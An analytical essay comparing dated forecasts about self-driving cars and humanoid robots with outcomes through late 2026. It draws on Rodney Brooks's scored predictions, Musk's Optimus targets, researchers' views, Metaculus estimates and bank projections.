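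Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who doubts that today's humanoids can become dexterous, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018. Most said that something would not happen before a given year, a few said that something would happen by a given year, and others said "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Every January he marks the predictions that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and he plans to continue until 2050.

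In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks scored seven more predictions early because he thought their outcomes were already clear. That left 19 unscored, none due before 2030. He thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist.

One of his forecasts that has held up is that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He originally meant cars that need no human help. He now also counts services like Waymo's, whose remote staff can step in, and still expects to be right. Waymo operated in 13 areas in November 2026 and would have to grow almost fourfold in a year to prove him wrong.

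Car and technology executives did far worse. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions they made about self-driving cars around 2017, though it may not be a fair sample. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late.

His clearest miss is also about taxis. He predicted that no driverless service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years earlier. He doesn't count it as a full miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers would. That seems a little generous, since passengers can already ride without a driver.

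Predictions of the form "no earlier than" also make a cautious forecaster look accurate. They are wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by setting every date at 2100. Brooks takes more of a risk when he predicts that something will happen by a given year, and some of those predictions have been too optimistic. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now considers that prediction "in grave danger". His forecast for 50 cities was right but his forecast for one city was wrong, so he seems to be better at judging how slowly a technology spreads than when it will first work.

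### What Brooks expects of robots

In 2018 Brooks gave 2028 as the earliest date for a robot that could help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He gave the same date for a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. He has already scored both predictions as correct, because he has seen no convincing demonstration of either robot.

Brooks's earliest dates for a robot that can get around almost any American home were 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. He now thinks even these may be too early. He argues that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people in them. Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in real homes. Figure's test in 30 rented homes shortly afterwards weakens his criticism, though his standard also includes steps, clutter and narrow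 gaps between furniture.

In 2025 Brooks added a prediction for the ten years to January 2036: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to be near, unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems for them. The dexterity prediction is hard to test because "pathetic" has no measure. Brooks allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic by comparison. Robots could be folding laundry and packing groceries in thousands of buildings by 2036 without proving him wrong.

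In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks expected that in fifteen years, or around 2040, there would be many "humanoids" that looked like neither people nor today's machines. He thought companies would replace the legs with wheels and fit one, two or three arms, many of them ending in simple grippers or suction cups, but still call the robots humanoids. Some would have cameras in their hands or low on their bodies. These machines would still be robots, so Brooks could be right about the human form and robotics could still turn out to be the most consequential result of AI.

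### Musk's targets for Optimus

Elon Musk has given more dates for humanoids than almost anyone else. The table compares some of them with what Tesla has done.

| When Musk said it | Target | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025, and "hopefully, high production for other companies in 2026" | A few hundred at most in 2025, and no deliveries to other companies |
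| January 2025 | Several thousand built in 2025, out of a planned 10,000 or so | A few hundred at most |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

In July 2024, Musk's target for high production of Optimus for other companies was the end of 2026, 29 months away. In October 2026, his target for the first deliveries to other companies was the end of 2027, 14 months away. The target date had therefore come only 15 months closer in 27 months. At that rate, the remaining 14 months would take about 25, and other companies would get their first Optimus in late 2028. This calculation understates the delay, because first deliveries are an easier target than high production. Two statements are limited evidence, but they suggest that Musk's dates are somewhat useful if one roughly doubles the wait.

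Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk thinks the robot still needs fingers soft enough for delicate objects but able to survive constant wear, since a robot's skin can't heal. The whole machine also has to last much longer than a month of use. Yi says that Tesla's quarterly report left the entry for Optimus production capacity blank, and that nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027. In early December, Musk put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026), so the October schedule has held for six weeks.

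Musk has also told Tesla's investors to expect a million Optimus robots by 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Forget "I, Robot"*. This is still possible. At the planned rate of 20,000 a week, Tesla would need 50 weeks to build a million robots, so it could reach that rate a year late and still build them during 2029.

Sceptics have also been wrong about Tesla. The website Metaculus combines many people's forecasts. Its question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) is whether Tesla will make at least 1,000 humanoids of one model before 2028. The combined forecast was 10% in June 2025 and 33% that October. By August 2026 Tesla was building several hundred a week, so it has probably passed 1,000 already, although the question also requires the robots to do tasks autonomously.

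State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reviews a forecast that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to make something customers needed. Instead, investment roughly doubled in 2025, to $3 billion. The doubts about customers were reasonable, but investors were betting that better AI models would make the robots useful later.

### Levine and Jang

Some researchers who build learning systems for robots expect success much sooner than Brooks does. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median date for robots able to run a household entirely on their own was 2030, meaning he thought it equally likely to happen before or after then.

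Figure's robots would have to halve their failure rate about every six months to go from finishing 56% of their chores to 99.9% by the end of 2030, which would be very fast. By October 2026, Levine's company sounded more cautious about real-world uses.

Eric Jang, who then led AI at the humanoid company 1X, made a broader argument in 2024 but gave no year for his forecast. He observed that once software agents act in the world, for example by ordering a taxi, they run into the problems that robot engineers already have. An agent has to detect when it is likely to be wrong, predict an action's effects before taking it, and learn from its own experience. Jang argued that if the problems are the same, software and robots should reach general intelligence at about the same time. He also thought that the hardware was ready and that capable robots might arrive as suddenly as ChatGPT did.

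Jang's argument has a gap, which he partly acknowledges: robots share the problems of software agents but also have their own, such as motors, electrical interference and the danger of fast-moving limbs. Since 2024 software has advanced much faster than robotics, and Tesla is still redesigning its robot's hand, so the hardware was not ready. However, GPT-6 Astra learned to operate robot arms without being built for it, which is the kind of spillover one would expect if Jang is right. His claim is about AGI, which hasn't arrived, so the evidence can't yet settle it.

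### What forecasting crowds expect

Epoch AI and Metaculus launched a series of questions about robotics in April 2026, when Denain and Rivière published their study of robot production. Metaculus showed these estimates on 5 December 2026, except the one for building a computer, which is from June and comes from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

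| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can robots on sale build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 | 19 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will an armed force deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
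| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million ground vehicles without crews in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| How many drone deliveries will there be in the busiest year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |

Only sixteen people made these forecasts, so a few new ones could move the numbers a lot. The estimate for four-legged robots was 40% in June, according to Metaculus' *Will any national military or state-affiliated armed forces deploy at least 5,000*. The estimate for ground vehicles looks about right. Ukraine had 15,000 in 2025 and expected 30,000 in 2026. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 480,000 in 2030, so a million would require it to grow about 2.4-fold a year. Most of these vehicles probably have remote drivers, so they would not count as robots here.

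The forecast date for building a computer is bolder because the job includes pressing small connectors into sockets, and robots still often fail to insert plugs.

An older question is about when someone will develop a reliable, general household robot. In October 2025 the median forecast was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038 (Metaculus (2024)). That is close to Brooks's original dates of 2030 and 2035 for a robot that can find its way around a home, but his were the earliest dates he expected for a much easier task.

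Forecasts of sales are harder to believe. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimated in October 2025 that about 3.5 million humanoids would be sold for housework before 2031. If output grows steadily from roughly 54,000 in 2026 to the 510,000 that IDC expects in 2030, makers will have built only about 1.1 million humanoids for all purposes by the end of that year.

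Banks have revised their forecasts so much that it is hard to give them any weight. In early 2024 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the humanoid market in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion. Eighteen months later investors valued a single robot maker, Figure, at $39 billion, when it had shipped about 150 robots (Activant Capital, *Robots*, 2026). Bank of America forecast in March 2026 that makers would ship 90,000 humanoids that year and that people would own 3 billion by 2060 (Fortune, 2026). The 2026 shipment forecast already looks about two-thirds too high. The publishers of such forecasts often want robot makers as clients. The investment firm William Blair, for example, discloses in its report on humanoids that it seeks business with the companies it covers.

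### Forecasts of AI in general

Several of the most dramatic robot scenarios begin with AGI, so its date matters too. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests.

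These dates don't cover physical work. If the panel is right, an industrial explosion that depends on AGI won't start before 2041. But the panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of that year's mathematical breakthroughs, and some members might give earlier dates now. Robots can also spread without AGI, as Waymo's driverless cars have.

In a debate Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Full automation, taken literally, includes physical work, so Erdil expects more than the panel was asked about, and sooner than the panel does. But if it arrived in 2040, that would leave about a year to build anything with it before 2041.

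### Why the dates differ

People who expect AGI within a few years tend to give early dates for robots, because they expect AGI to solve the remaining engineering problems. But people who agree about AGI can still disagree about robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one debater argues that if AI became good enough to operate today's robot bodies, the main question would be how many of them factories could make. The other replies that those bodies are not good enough, because no humanoid on sale can handle objects nearly as well as a person.

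Levine and Brooks disagree about data in a similar way. Levine expects working robots to collect data that improves later robots, so that progress speeds up once enough of them are useful. Brooks thinks companies are recording the wrong kind of data and that more of it would not help much. This dispute should be the easiest to settle, by checking whether the failure rates of robots trained mainly on video keep falling over the next few years.

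Forecasts differ most on adoption. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than ten times as many as IDC expects the whole world to have built by then. Brooks replies that no technology, including mobile phones and the internet, has ever spread that fast.

He points to SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as a fast case and admits he didn't foresee its growth. Its cumulative launches grew about 38% a year for eight years. If the total number of humanoids ever built, now around 75,000, grew at that rate until the end of 2041, it would reach about nine million, enough to do less than half a percent of the world's physical work. That pace is probably too slow to assume if the robots become useful, because a rocket launch costs tens of millions of dollars and humanoid production more than tripled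 in 2026.
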